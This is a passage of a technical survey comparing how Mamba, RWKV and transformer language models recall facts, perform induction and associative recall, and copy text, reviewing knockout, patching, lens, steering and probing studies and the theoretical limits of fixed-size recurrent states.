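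Sen Sharma and colleagues tried the subtraction, but Mamba could often still use information from the removed token. This was probably because of the short convolution, which mixes each token into the next three before the state update. Removing the term for "Tower" leaves traces of it in the terms for the following tokens, and the nonlinear function after the convolution makes those traces hard to subtract exactly.

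They used a coarser intervention instead. For a chosen token and ten neighbouring layers, they replaced the input to the convolution with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which hides the token from all later ones. Hiding the subject in the earliest layers, where the model combines the subject's tokens into one entity, lowered the probability of the right answer. Hiding it at layers 43 to 48 also lowered the probability, which fits the changeover that tracing had found. Hiding the other words of the prompt in early-middle layers reduced the probability by up to 50%.

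Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut single connections between chosen tokens by setting the weight between them to zero across nine consecutive layers. They tested Mamba-1 (the original Mamba), Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, with Llama 3 and Mistral as additional transformers. The main test used 672 facts that every model completed correctly.

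| Connection cut | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to last token | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers | Large drop in late-middle layers |
| Relation words to last token | Matters only in later layers | Matters only in later layers | Matters most in the earliest layers |
| First token to last token | Little effect | Little effect | Large drop |
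| Last token to itself | Drop, then a sharp rise, in the last layers | Little effect | Little effect |

The top row confirms the most important flow in the 2024 study, using a more precise cut and more models. The drop in the Mamba models is centred at about 70% of their depth, close to the layers that Sen Sharma and colleagues identified. Endy and colleagues did not repeat the causal tracing or the edits, so their work adds no evidence about the early site or the role of W_o.

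The convolution remains a problem for this method because Endy and colleagues cut only the state update. In one of their prompts, "Beats Music is owned by", the convolution at "by" reaches back three tokens to "Music". Some information about the subject can bypass the cut this way in every layer, so the knockout probably understates how much Mamba depends on the subject.

The earlier study hid the relation words from all later tokens and found that they mattered in early-middle layers. The newer study hid them only from the last token and found that they mattered only in later layers. Mamba may first combine the relation words with one another and pass the result to the last token later, which would account for both results.

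Some differences between the architectures are better supported than others. Nearly all the transformers depended strongly on the first token, while none of the Mamba models did. GPT-2's early reliance on relation words may be specific to that model, because Endy and colleagues do not list it as a trait GPT-2 shares with Llama 3 and Mistral. None of these transformers shares its training data with Mamba, so running the same cuts on Pythia, which does, would make the comparison cleaner.

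Cutting the last token's connection to itself in Mamba-1's final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. The cut may make the model more confident in whichever token it already ranks first. The test used only facts that the model had answered correctly, 672 in all, so extra confidence would always look like better recall. Repeating the cut on facts that Mamba gets wrong would test this explanation. If the probability of its wrong answers also rises to nearly 1, the effect has little to do with facts.

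Endy and colleagues also divided Mamba's channels by how quickly their state decays. Cutting only the slowest-decaying third between the subject and the last token had almost the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest-decaying third had little or no effect. This is reassuring but almost follows from the design, because a channel that forgets within a few tokens retains little information about the subject by the last token.

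### Whether left-to-right prediction explains the pattern

Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the shared pattern comes from the task rather than the architecture. A model that reads from left to right can identify a subject only once it reaches the subject's last token, so that token is the natural place to look up facts about it. They expect other models that predict text in order to behave the same way.

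Masked diffusion models fill in hidden words in any order and can see text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, including masked diffusion models, and found the same two sites in all of them, though recall was more spread out in the diffusion models. The two sites therefore do not require left-to-right prediction. Models with similar sites may still look up facts differently. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the first attention layer of a diffusion model already mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the early feed-forward layers use this mixture to look up the fact. Transformers that predict in order instead gather facts about the subject largely independently of the relation and select the relevant one later.

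Even ordinary transformers differ in which components they use to recall facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 transformers. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, and early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models. The evidence on Qwen is mixed. Replacing the outputs of those attention layers with corrupted ones barely reduced the effect, and only blocking the outputs entirely supported the conclusion. If the Qwen finding holds, some transformers also lack GPT's early feed-forward site, so Mamba's missing early-site component is weaker evidence of a separate recall mechanism than a comparison with Pythia alone suggests.

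### Early readouts, steering vectors and probes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that many techniques built for transformers do not directly apply to Mamba and RWKV. This is true of attention knockout, which had to be adapted and still leaks information. Tools that only read or change the residual stream should transfer more easily, and *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them.

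The logit lens applies a model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to a middle layer's vector to get a prediction. The tuned lens first passes the vector through an affine map trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction. As in transformers, the tuned lens was more accurate than the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV-4, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

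Mamba's early-layer readouts were worse than Pythia's at the same relative depth for every model size. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because Mamba uses the same embedding matrix for input and output tokens, so an early-layer vector decodes to the token the model has just read. This explains the logit lens results well but is less convincing for the tuned lens, whose trained map could undo much of the effect.

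Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. Paulo and colleagues computed the vector as the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour, such as hallucination, and answers that do not. They tested seven behaviours on Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size also pretrained on SlimPajama. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and some behaviours hardly changed in either model. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 responded to steering less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently across layers.

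Adding a steering vector to a recurrent model's state worked, but adding it on top of residual steering brought only a slight further change, perhaps because the residual vector already alters the state. These modest effects do not support the expectation that recurrent models would be easier to steer because their fixed-size state compresses the whole past.

The third experiment concerns facts more directly. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and wrongly when it mentions "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard Bob questions. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the tasks, a logistic-regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and the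 other probing methods did as well or slightly better on Mamba. A detector that used unusual probe outputs to tell Bob prompts from Alice prompts did slightly worse on Mamba with every probing method.

Probes can therefore recover some correct answers from both models even when the models' output is false. On two arithmetic tasks, the probes performed at chance for both models, probably because neither could reliably do the hard versions. All these tools rely on later layers reading the residual stream roughly linearly. Transformers, Mamba and RWKV share this property, so the tools' success is weak evidence about how each model looks up facts.

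### A bottleneck in Mamba's late layers

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, claim a larger difference between the families. They measured perplexity on prompts with a missing fact before and after removing parts of the activations of Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small. In Mamba, they removed "delta-sensitive" subspaces, whose activations vary most with the step size Δ. Perplexity rose for all nine relations in Mamba, while in GPT-2 it fell for seven and rose for two.

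Mohan and colleagues report a 394.1% increase for Mamba, but that figure is for a single relation, a programme's original television network. The average over the nine relations is about 198%, and the largest increase, for capital cities, is 475%. They interpret the contrast with GPT-2 as a sign that Mamba packs facts into relatively few overlapping subspaces. Yet their selection at layer 20 labels 668 of Mamba's 768 activation dimensions as delta-sensitive, and removing that many would damage most models. GPT-2 has no Δ, so its ablation can only be a rough counterpart. Its perplexity improved, which suggests that the ablation did not remove the parts it uses for these facts.

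Several measurements led them to conclude that layer 20 of 24 is a bottleneck, and they tried to relieve it by multiplying 435 of its activation dimensions by 5 and another 155 by 2. They chose these factors using text from the Pile and report an average gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. Some of the figures for Mamba conflict. They report an average gain of 23.32% but a largest gain of only 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, while a separate table shows the steered and unsteered models both scoring 72.5% on IFEval. Steering other layers lowered accuracy, so that table suggests layer 20 is the least harmful layer to steer but doesn't prove it is a bottleneck.

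An appendix compares the circuits of Mamba and GPT-2 and gives an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23, with only 5% of features transferable. The apparent conflict with the close feature matches that Wang and colleagues found between Mamba and Pythia may come from differences in setup. Mamba and GPT-2 had different training data, and the sparse autoencoders compress 768 numbers into 230, whereas those of Wang and colleagues expanded them into 24,576 features. Dictionaries that small merge features, possibly in different ways in each model. Repeating the comparison with Pythia-160M, a copy of it trained from a different seed, and full-size dictionaries would show how much of the gap between 0.78 and 0.23 comes from the architecture.

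## Induction and associative recall in small and pretrained models

A language model learns facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location in training, but it also has to use information that appears only in its prompt. Repetition is the simplest case. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and "Harry" comes up again, "Potter" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never occurred in the training data. Researchers call this kind of completion "induction".

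Gu and Dao used induction as an early test of Mamba. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of only 16. Mamba solved the task perfectly, even on sequences of 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. No other model generalized beyond twice the training length, although memory limits kept Gu and Dao from testing the attention models on more than 16,384 tokens. The test shows that Mamba can do induction when it only has to remember one relevant token and ignore the rest, but not how it does so.

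### The two attention heads behind induction

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains the transformer's method on the sequence A B C A B, which should continue with C. An attention head at the second B can easily find the first B, because the tokens are identical. But it needs the token after the first B, and at the start nothing in the vector for C records that C follows B. Two heads in different layers solve this together:

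1. At every token, a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the token just before and adds that token's identity to the current residual vector. The vector for C now also contains the information that C follows B.
2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer looks for tokens that follow a B. It finds C, attends to it and copies it into the prediction.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match for the last B |
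|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing | No |
| 2 | B | A | No |
| 3 | C | B | Yes |
| 4 | A | C | No |
| 5 | B | A | No |

Suppose the induction head's query has a dot product of 6 with the matching key and 0 with the other four. Softmax then puts e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or 99%, of the attention weight on C. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this arrangement K-composition, meaning that an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's keys.

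Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, reduce the two heads to one formula. If eₜ is the vector of token t and e the vector of the current token, then

output = Σ aₜ W_V eₜ, where aₜ is proportional to exp(eₜ₋₁ᵀ W e)

The weight on token t depends on how well token t−1 matches the current token, but the head copies token t. W and W_V are learned matrices.

To rule out memorised word pairs, Gonon and colleagues trained models on sequences of random vectors. The last vector is a noisy, transformed copy of an earlier one, and the model has to produce the vector that followed the earlier one. They tried Llama 3 and GPT-2 designs with 2 to 32 layers. Every transformer that solved the task had both kinds of head, with the previous-token head in an earlier layer, and the heads formed during a sudden drop in the loss. Recurrent and convolutional models (GRU, S4, H3 and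 Hyena) of similar size and using a similar amount of computation levelled off at a much higher loss, even with 30 times as many training steps. The comparison did not include Mamba.

### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Associative recall is a version of induction in which researchers can vary the number of pairs to remember. The prompt lists keys with their values and ends with one of the keys:

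A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The answer is 3. A model could solve this with the transformer circuit above or in some other way, and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained several architectures from scratch on the task and used causal interventions to find out how each one solved it.

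Arora and colleagues used prompts with 32 pairs, drawn from 8,192 symbols, followed by a divider token and a single query. They trained each model on about 100,000 such prompts and computed the loss only on the answer. The standard models had two layers, with vectors of 16 to 256 numbers. For every size, the researchers tried a range of learning rates.

For the intervention, they first corrupt the key. If the prompt becomes A 2 X 3 F 9 D 1 C, it no longer says what belongs to C. They then run the corrupted prompt again with one vector between the two layers replaced by its counterpart from the original run. The position at which this brings back the answer shows how far the first layer had got:

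- If restoring the vector at the value (3) works, the first layer has already attached the key C to the value, and the second layer looks it up. This is the transformer circuit.
- If restoring the vector at the query (the last C) works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer, and the second layer has nothing left to do.
- If only restoring the vector at the key itself works, the first layer has moved nothing, and the second layer does the whole job.

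Arora and colleagues score each attempt by the share of the lost probability that it restores, the same ratio used in causal tracing. They left out models in which corrupting the key lowered the probability by less than 0.01, because those models had learned almost nothing that could be restored.

| Architecture | How it mixes tokens | Best accuracy | Position where restoring works |
|---|---|---|---|
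| Attention | Softmax attention | 100% | Value |
| Based | Short convolution in one layer, linear attention in the next | 99% | Value |
| Mamba | Short convolution and a state that depends on the token | 91% | Query |
| Hyena | Long convolutions with gates | About 30% | Query |
| H3 | Short convolution and a non-selective state, with gates | Fails | Query |
| BaseConv | Convolutions with gates | Fails | Value, in the one model above the threshold |

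Attention reached 100% with vectors of 32 numbers, while Mamba needed 256 for its best score. A January 2026 revision adds a seventh architecture, DeltaNet, which is Gated DeltaNet without the fading. Like Mamba, it seems to do the whole task in one layer, with the answer already present at the query.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Arora and colleagues concluded that most state-space models, including Mamba, do not learn induction and instead use a mechanism they called direct retrieval. Experiments with the number of layers supported this conclusion. A one-layer Mamba reached 96%, slightly more than a two-layer one, whereas attention and Based failed with a single layer because their method needs two. Three-layer Mamba models usually did the recall in the first layer, sometimes in the last, and never in the middle.

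Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, also found that one-layer attention has limited performance on a multi-query version of the task, which recurrent models can solve. But the layer count may be weaker evidence about attention than it seems. Arora and colleagues cite earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, in which a single attention layer could learn induction once it had a convolution of length two. A single layer is evidently enough for either family if something inside it can access the previous token.

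Plain attention uses position information to retrieve earlier tokens. When Arora and colleagues removed the position embeddings (learned vectors that mark where each token stands), attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%. The state-space models generally did better without them, since they already process tokens in order.

### What the short convolution does in Mamba

Restoring vectors between layers cannot show what happens inside a layer, so in the revision Arora and colleagues looked inside Mamba's first layer. In the models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the short convolution moved the information about each pair to the next key, which for the pair C 3 is the token F. The convolution has a width of four, so at F it covers F, 3, C and 2, including both halves of the pair. The state then carries the pair to the query.

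Arora and colleagues now define induction by its two stages, associating key and value and then retrieving the value, and conclude that Mamba performs induction too. Their measurements at the query did not change, but they found that "direct retrieval" includes an association step inside the layer.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, write down a complete circuit that works in one layer. They strip Mamba of its gate, its nonlinear functions and its decay, and give it a convolution of width two. The input projection makes two copies of each token's vector, and the convolution shifts one of them by a token. At position t the state therefore receives the pair (xₜ₋₁, xₜ). The layer writes this pair into its state under a key made from xₜ₋₁, and reads the state with a query made from xₜ. With every symbol on its own perpendicular direction, the part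 of the output that holds the value is

output at t = Σ x_s (x_{s−1} · xₜ)

where s runs over all positions up to t. The dot product is 1 if the token before s is the same symbol as the query, and 0 otherwise.

On the prompt A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, this layer stores 2 under A, C under 2, 3 under C, F under 3, and so on. At the last C, it retrieves the 3 stored under C. Entries such as C under 2 are useless but harmless, because no query matches 2. A model of realistic size cannot give thousands of symbols mutually perpendicular vectors, so the vectors overlap slightly and every stored pair adds some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues projected a trained model's compressed state back onto the vocabulary and found the prompt's pairs in a recognisable pattern, which suggests that models learn a scheme of this kind.

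If the convolution associates keys with values, removing it should ruin recall, as Arora and colleagues found for Mamba on this task. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, measured the effect in other models by adding or removing only the convolution. Their one-layer models all had 1,024 numbers of state, and the prompts had 32 key-value pairs. A model that ignores which value belongs to which key would get about 7% right.

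| Model | Without the convolution | With the convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, standard learning rate | 52% | 98% |
| Gated DeltaNet, best learning rate for each | 87% | 99.9% |
| Mamba-2, standard learning rate | 15% | 59% |

The second row matters because Okpekpe and Orvieto had argued that a well-chosen learning rate recovers much of Mamba's recall without the convolution. Boesch and Wee find the same for Gated DeltaNet, where tuning the learning rate shrinks the convolution's benefit from 47 points to 13. But their Mamba-2 without a convolution did not exceed 17% at any of the three learning rates they tried. The two studies therefore disagree about the Mamba family, and it is hard to say which is right. Boesch and Wee acknowledge that their version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one and present their results as preliminary.

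The differences between models disappeared when the state was large enough. With vectors of 128 numbers instead of 32, every model solved every version of the task. A harder test included distractor pairs that had the same keys as the real pairs but different values. The model with a convolution learned this test in 9 of 10 training runs and the model without one learned it in none, even though both had two layers.

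A convolution isn't sufficient either, since H3 and Hyena both have one and failed in the experiments by Arora and colleagues. This is likely because their long-range memory applies the same fixed rule to every token, whereas Mamba's token-dependent update can write each pair under its own key.

Training also affects whether a model learns the circuit. When Boesch and Wee placed four pairs before a long sequence of distractors, a model that could handle 32 pairs without distractors scored at chance (2%). The same architecture reached 100% after they trained it on short distances first and lengthened them gradually. With that schedule 7 of 10 runs succeeded, compared with 1 of 10 without it. A small recurrent model may therefore fail to recall because of its training rather than its architecture, and the experiments with a single training recipe do not separate these causes.

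### Recall over trees

In associative recall, each value comes right after its key, so a convolution with a fixed reach works well. In natural language, the distance between related words varies. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork", the sentence "The chicken was eaten by" should end with "John", but any number of words could separate the person from the food. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, to capture this variation.

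A random grammar builds each document out of nested phrases, and the last symbol of a phrase is the parent of the others. Suppose the phrase "a h" sits inside a larger phrase that ends in k, making the document "a h b k". The parent of a is h, and the parent of both h and b is k. The model receives the document, a divider and one symbol, and must output that symbol's parent. For a and b the parent is one place to the right, but for h it is two, so always copying the symbol at a fixed distance doesn't work.

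With a vocabulary of 20 symbols, Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size. In a variant of the first version with longer phrases, Mamba reached 92% and attention reached 81%. Most of the mechanisms carried over from the simpler task. Restoring the value position recovered most of the accuracy in attention, Based and BaseConv, while the other models again relied on the key or the query.

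Removing Mamba's short convolution had ruined recall on the simple task, but when Arora and colleagues removed it on trees, Mamba surprisingly still reached 93%, ahead of Based (92%) and BaseConv (90%). Without the convolution, or with one of width one (which cannot mix tokens), intervening at the value position now restored the answer. Mamba's first layer had used its state to attach the key to the value, and its second layer had looked it up, which is the layout that attention uses.

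Mamba can therefore learn the transformer's two-layer arrangement, but whether it does depends on the task and on which components are available. It is unclear why the state can take over the association step on trees but not in the simple task. The tree task's small vocabulary may help, which could be tested by retraining the model without a convolution on the simple task with only 20 symbols. The grammar also makes some parent-child pairs more common than others, so a model can partly succeed by memorising them, and this might help it learn the rest during training.

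Memorisation also inflates the accuracies on trees. When Arora and colleagues withheld 20% of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training, attention scored 96% on the familiar pairs and 68% on the withheld ones. Mamba came second on the withheld pairs, with a best result of 65%. H3 does poorly on familiar pairs but beat Mamba on the withheld ones at three of the five sizes. All the models except BaseConv used the same positions for familiar and withheld pairs; BaseConv relied on the value much less for the withheld ones. There is no sign here that the transformer's layout generalises better than Mamba's.

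### The induction circuit in Mamba-130M

All these models learned a single artificial task. Wang and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to match many of Mamba-130M's features to Pythia's, also traced how the pretrained Mamba-130M completes a repeated pattern. The sequences had the form A B … A, where the correct continuation is B, and the two As were 8 to 128 tokens apart.

Their method, path patching, is a narrower version of ordinary patching, in which the change can affect the output only along chosen routes while everything else keeps its original value. The researchers measured how much the logit of B fell. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and a drop of 9 divides the token's odds by about 8,000.)

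They worked backwards from the output in three steps:

1. They replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time, with the state from a sequence that had a different token in place of B. Only layer 17 mattered much. Layers count from 0 to 23, so this is three quarters of the way through the network.
2. They replaced the inputs to that layer's state one position at a time. The only one with a large effect was at the token after B, not at B itself.
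3. They replaced the inputs to the convolution that feeds this position. Both A and B mattered, so the convolution is what brings them together.

These are the average changes in the logit of B:

| What Wang and colleagues replaced | 8 tokens apart | 32 tokens apart | 128 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of layer 17 before the second A | −9.7 | −8.7 | −8.4 |
| State of layer 20 before the second A | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
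| Input to layer 17's state at the token after B | −9.7 | −16.8 | −9.1 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution at B | −9.1 | −14.0 | −9.5 |
| Input to layer 17's convolution at the first A | −8.3 | −11.4 | −9.0 |

Layer 17's effect hardly fades as the distance grows, while layer 20's falls by two thirds. These figures are rough. At 32 tokens, replacing only the input at the token after B lowers the logit about twice as much as replacing layer 17's whole state, even though the input is just one contribution to that state. This may be because each measurement used a different set of 128 random sequences.

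Wang and colleagues describe the remaining layers as mostly irrelevant, but layer 12 is an exception at longer distances. Replacing its state lowered the logit by 2.2 at 64 tokens and 1.9 at 128, more than replacing layer 20's state did at either distance. Mamba-130M may have a second, weaker route that operates when the repetition is further away. The longest distance they tested was only a sixteenth of the length of the model's training texts.

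The pair enters the state one token late. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and also found it in indirect object identification, where a model given "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" should continue with "Brandon". Information about each name entered the state at the token after the name. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the same task in Mamba-370M, the smallest Mamba that did well on it (about 96% on their sentences). They partly reverse-engineered the circuit with tools made for transformers and conclude that such tools work well on Mamba.

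Mohan and colleagues offer another, much weaker kind of evidence for induction in Mamba. They compared the recurrent states at matching positions of a repeated sequence, found a high cosine similarity, and took it to mean that Mamba recognises the repetition. But *Lost in State Space* found that Mamba's states can be almost parallel even for unrelated sentences, so the result means little without a comparison to positions that don't match.

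### Where the pair ends up, and whether the algorithm is the same

The one-token delay in the pretrained model agrees with what Arora and colleagues found in small models. In their prompts, each value is followed by the next key, and Mamba's convolution puts the key-value pair at that next key. Attention and Based attach the key at the value itself, as does Mamba without convolution on trees. The delay therefore seems to be associated with Mamba's convolution rather than its fixed-size state.

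Yet Mamba does not have to wait until the token after the value to store a key-value pair. The circuit of Koren and colleagues stores each pair at the value token, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba could do the same and that they don't know why it doesn't. One reason may be that the delay does little harm. A Mamba block updates its state before reading it, so even in the shortest possible repetition, A B A, the pair is stored in time for the second A to retrieve it. More speculatively, waiting might keep the roles separate, since the key and value then come from the two previous tokens and the current token serves only as the query. A convolution of width two could not produce the delay, because at the token after B it would no longer reach A.

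Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This claim is best supported if "algorithm" means the sequence of steps. Both models attach a token to the one before it, using a previous-token head in the transformer and a convolution in Mamba. They then store the result as a key-value pair and retrieve the value when the key returns. The formulas from Gonon and colleagues for a transformer and from Koren and colleagues for a simplified Mamba also have the same form. Both sum over the tokens so far, weighting each token by how well its predecessor matches the current token.

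The formulas differ in how they turn matches into weights. Softmax amplifies the best match and suppresses the rest, so a transformer can pick out one entry even when several keys are slightly similar. Mamba has no such step and adds up everything in its state, including noise from the other pairs. That state also has a fixed size and must hold all the pairs at once. Two models that follow the same steps can therefore fail under different conditions. On 32 pairs, attention scored 100% and Mamba 91%, an early sign of this difference.

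A transformer also spreads the circuit over two layers, whereas a single Mamba block can hold all of it. This matters when looking for the circuit in a new model, because the search that works on attention (looking at the value position between layers) found nothing in Mamba and at first led Arora and colleagues to the opposite conclusion.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively, and their patching stopped at the state. Changing the first A alone lowers the logit of B by 8 to 11, which shows that the pair is stored under something that depends on A. But in Mamba the current token affects the output through both the read-out weights and the gate, and the experiments do not separate the two. If the read-out weights do the matching, they closely resemble an attention head's query. If the gate does much of it, by letting through only certain channels,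 Mamba's retrieval step is a different operation from the transformer's. Patching the two separately at the second A would show how much each contributes.

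## Copying and the limit of a fixed-size state

Small Mamba models recalled key-value pairs less accurately than attention models, although both follow much the same steps. One possible reason is that Mamba's state cannot grow with the text. A fixed-size state provably cannot store an arbitrarily long text, but Mamba models fail on texts far shorter than their state could store. The rest of the gap must come from how they write to the state and read from it, or from too little training on recall.

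### The counting argument

Suppose a model reads a string of n tokens, followed by a marker that asks for a copy. From then on its output depends only on its state, because its only further inputs are the tokens it generates itself. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it gives the same output for both and is wrong for at least one. A state of S bits has 2^S possible values and a vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ strings, so

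share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2^S / Vⁿ

A model with S bits of state can't copy every string of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V once n log₂ V exceeds S. With 4 bits of state and an alphabet of four letters, it could copy all 16 strings of two letters, but at most 16 of the 64 strings of three letters. Each further random token divides the maximum share of strings it can copy by V, so accuracy on whole strings falls sharply just past the limit. Accuracy per token can fall more slowly, because the model can still store the beginning of the string.

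Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove this limit for any model with a finite set of states, a rule for updating the state and a rule for choosing the next token, which includes Mamba, linear attention and LSTMs. The proof holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation, but assumes that all strings are equally likely. Ordinary text is more predictable, so a model could compress it and copy longer passages.

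They also prove that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings with few errors, and that its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string length. The construction extends the induction circuit from matching one token to matching several. The first layer combines the n tokens before each position into a key. The second finds the key that matches the last n tokens of the copy and outputs the token that followed them in the original string. This fails only if a run of n tokens occurs twice in the string. For strings of 300 random letters and n = 5, the probability of a repeat is below 300² / 26⁵, or 0.8%.

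The counting argument also applies to the transformer, which meets the memory requirement by storing more as the text grows. Jelassi and colleagues note that its memory use is close to the minimum that copying requires.

### Questions about a single token

The limit applies to questions with one-token answers as well as to copying a whole text. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, consider four tasks: finding the token at a given position, associative recall, finding what follows a given run of tokens, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. They prove that a recurrent model cannot solve any of these for long texts if its memory in bits grows more slowly than the length of the text. A transformer of constant size can solve all four if its numerical precision grows logarithmically with that length.

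In the proof, one person, Alice, runs the model on the text and sends its state to another, Bob, who feeds in the question and reads off the answer. Alice doesn't know the question, so the state has to work for every possible question. In the position task, Bob could recover the whole text by restarting from the same state and asking about each position in turn, so the state must be large enough to store the whole text.

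Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, does not help it recover text that its state has lost. The model computes this reasoning from the state and the question, so the extra tokens add no information about the text. Wen and colleagues show, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, that chain of thought does let recurrent models solve some other problems that they couldn't solve without it.

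This proof depends on the text coming before the question. If the question comes first, the state only has to hold the question and, later, the answer.

Some tasks require retrieval even though they don't appear to. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a network of nodes and edges is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two nodes. In their construction, each ordinary node has an edge to one of two hubs, and one extra edge joins two neighbouring nodes. The network is a tree only if those two nodes are connected to different hubs. Since the extra edge could join any neighbouring pair, a model that reads it last must have remembered which hub every node is connected to.

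Wen and colleagues trained Mamba and Llama-style transformers with 0.5 to 2 million parameters on such graphs. Neither could solve the task without chain of thought. With it, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes, and the transformers consistently did better. The researchers consider this consistent with their theory, but the theorem can't explain it, because a single Mamba channel has enough room to store the whole graph. Listing all the edges of such a 64-node graph in order takes about 360 bits, or twelve 32-bit numbers, and each channel holds 16 numbers.

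Wen and colleagues consider two remedies:

- The model writes a search pattern (a regular expression), and a program runs it over the earlier text and inserts the first match. With this tool, a simple linear RNN whose memory grows only logarithmically with the text can solve all four tasks in a few steps. In principle it can also solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- A single transformer layer on top of the recurrent model has the same effect in theory, which is one motivation for hybrids.

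Both keep the text, or a vector for every token of it, outside the recurrent state, so neither contradicts the bound. A search tool that only returns the token after a given key would not be enough for the position task. If every second token is the same symbol, looking up any other token returns that symbol, regardless of the token's position. Wen and colleagues present the search tool as a way to understand the bottleneck, not as a practical method, because no training data for it exists.

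They also tested language models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, and two models distilled from it (trained to imitate it), a Mamba and a hybrid. As the number of paragraphs rose from two to eight, in random order, Mamba's accuracy fell the most. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, all three models' accuracy stayed stable, so prompt length alone did not explain the drop. The test covered only 350 questions, chosen because every model answered them correctly when given just the useful paragraphs.

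### The copying and phone-book experiments of 2024

Jelassi and colleagues also trained models from scratch to copy random strings of letters. The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters each, and the largest LSTM they managed to train had about 40 million.

Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the LSTM didn't learn the task. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed 10 times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed 100 times as many.

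To test whether the models had learned a general rule, the researchers trained them on strings of up to 50 letters until every model was perfect, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately beyond 50 letters. The transformers declined more gradually, and one stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. That transformer used the position scheme from the proof, in which some attention heads can see only the last few tokens.

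This transformer also seems to use the method from the proof. In strings with a deliberately repeated run of letters, its accuracy began to fall only when the run reached five letters, which suggests that the model matches about five letters at a time.

In a related test, models trained on strings of at most 30 letters had to give the letters that follow a particular run in a string. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on longer strings when the run was given after the string, but when it was given before the string they generalised perfectly and beat some of the transformers. This fits the counting argument, in which the order of the input matters.

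Pretrained models showed a similar gap. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba models of similar sizes, without any further training:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy a passage of web text after seeing it twice | The smallest Pythia far outperformed the largest Mamba |
| The same with the words shuffled | Both did worse; the largest Mamba copied no passage of 300 tokens correctly |
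| Find a person's number in a phone book | The smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba from about 70 entries |
| Answer questions about a paragraph (2.8-billion models only) | Similar on short paragraphs; Mamba declined faster with length |

In all but the last of these, an answer counted only if the whole string was correct. This exaggerates small differences, because a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each token right would copy only 5% of 300-token passages without error.

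Jelassi and colleagues interpret the shuffled-word result as a sign of limited memory, since shuffled text is harder to compress. Another explanation seems at least as good. A model copying ordinary text can fill gaps in its memory by predicting a likely next word, and shuffling makes such predictions much less useful. Imperfect recall would then produce more errors even if the state had plenty of room.

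### How much Mamba-130M could store

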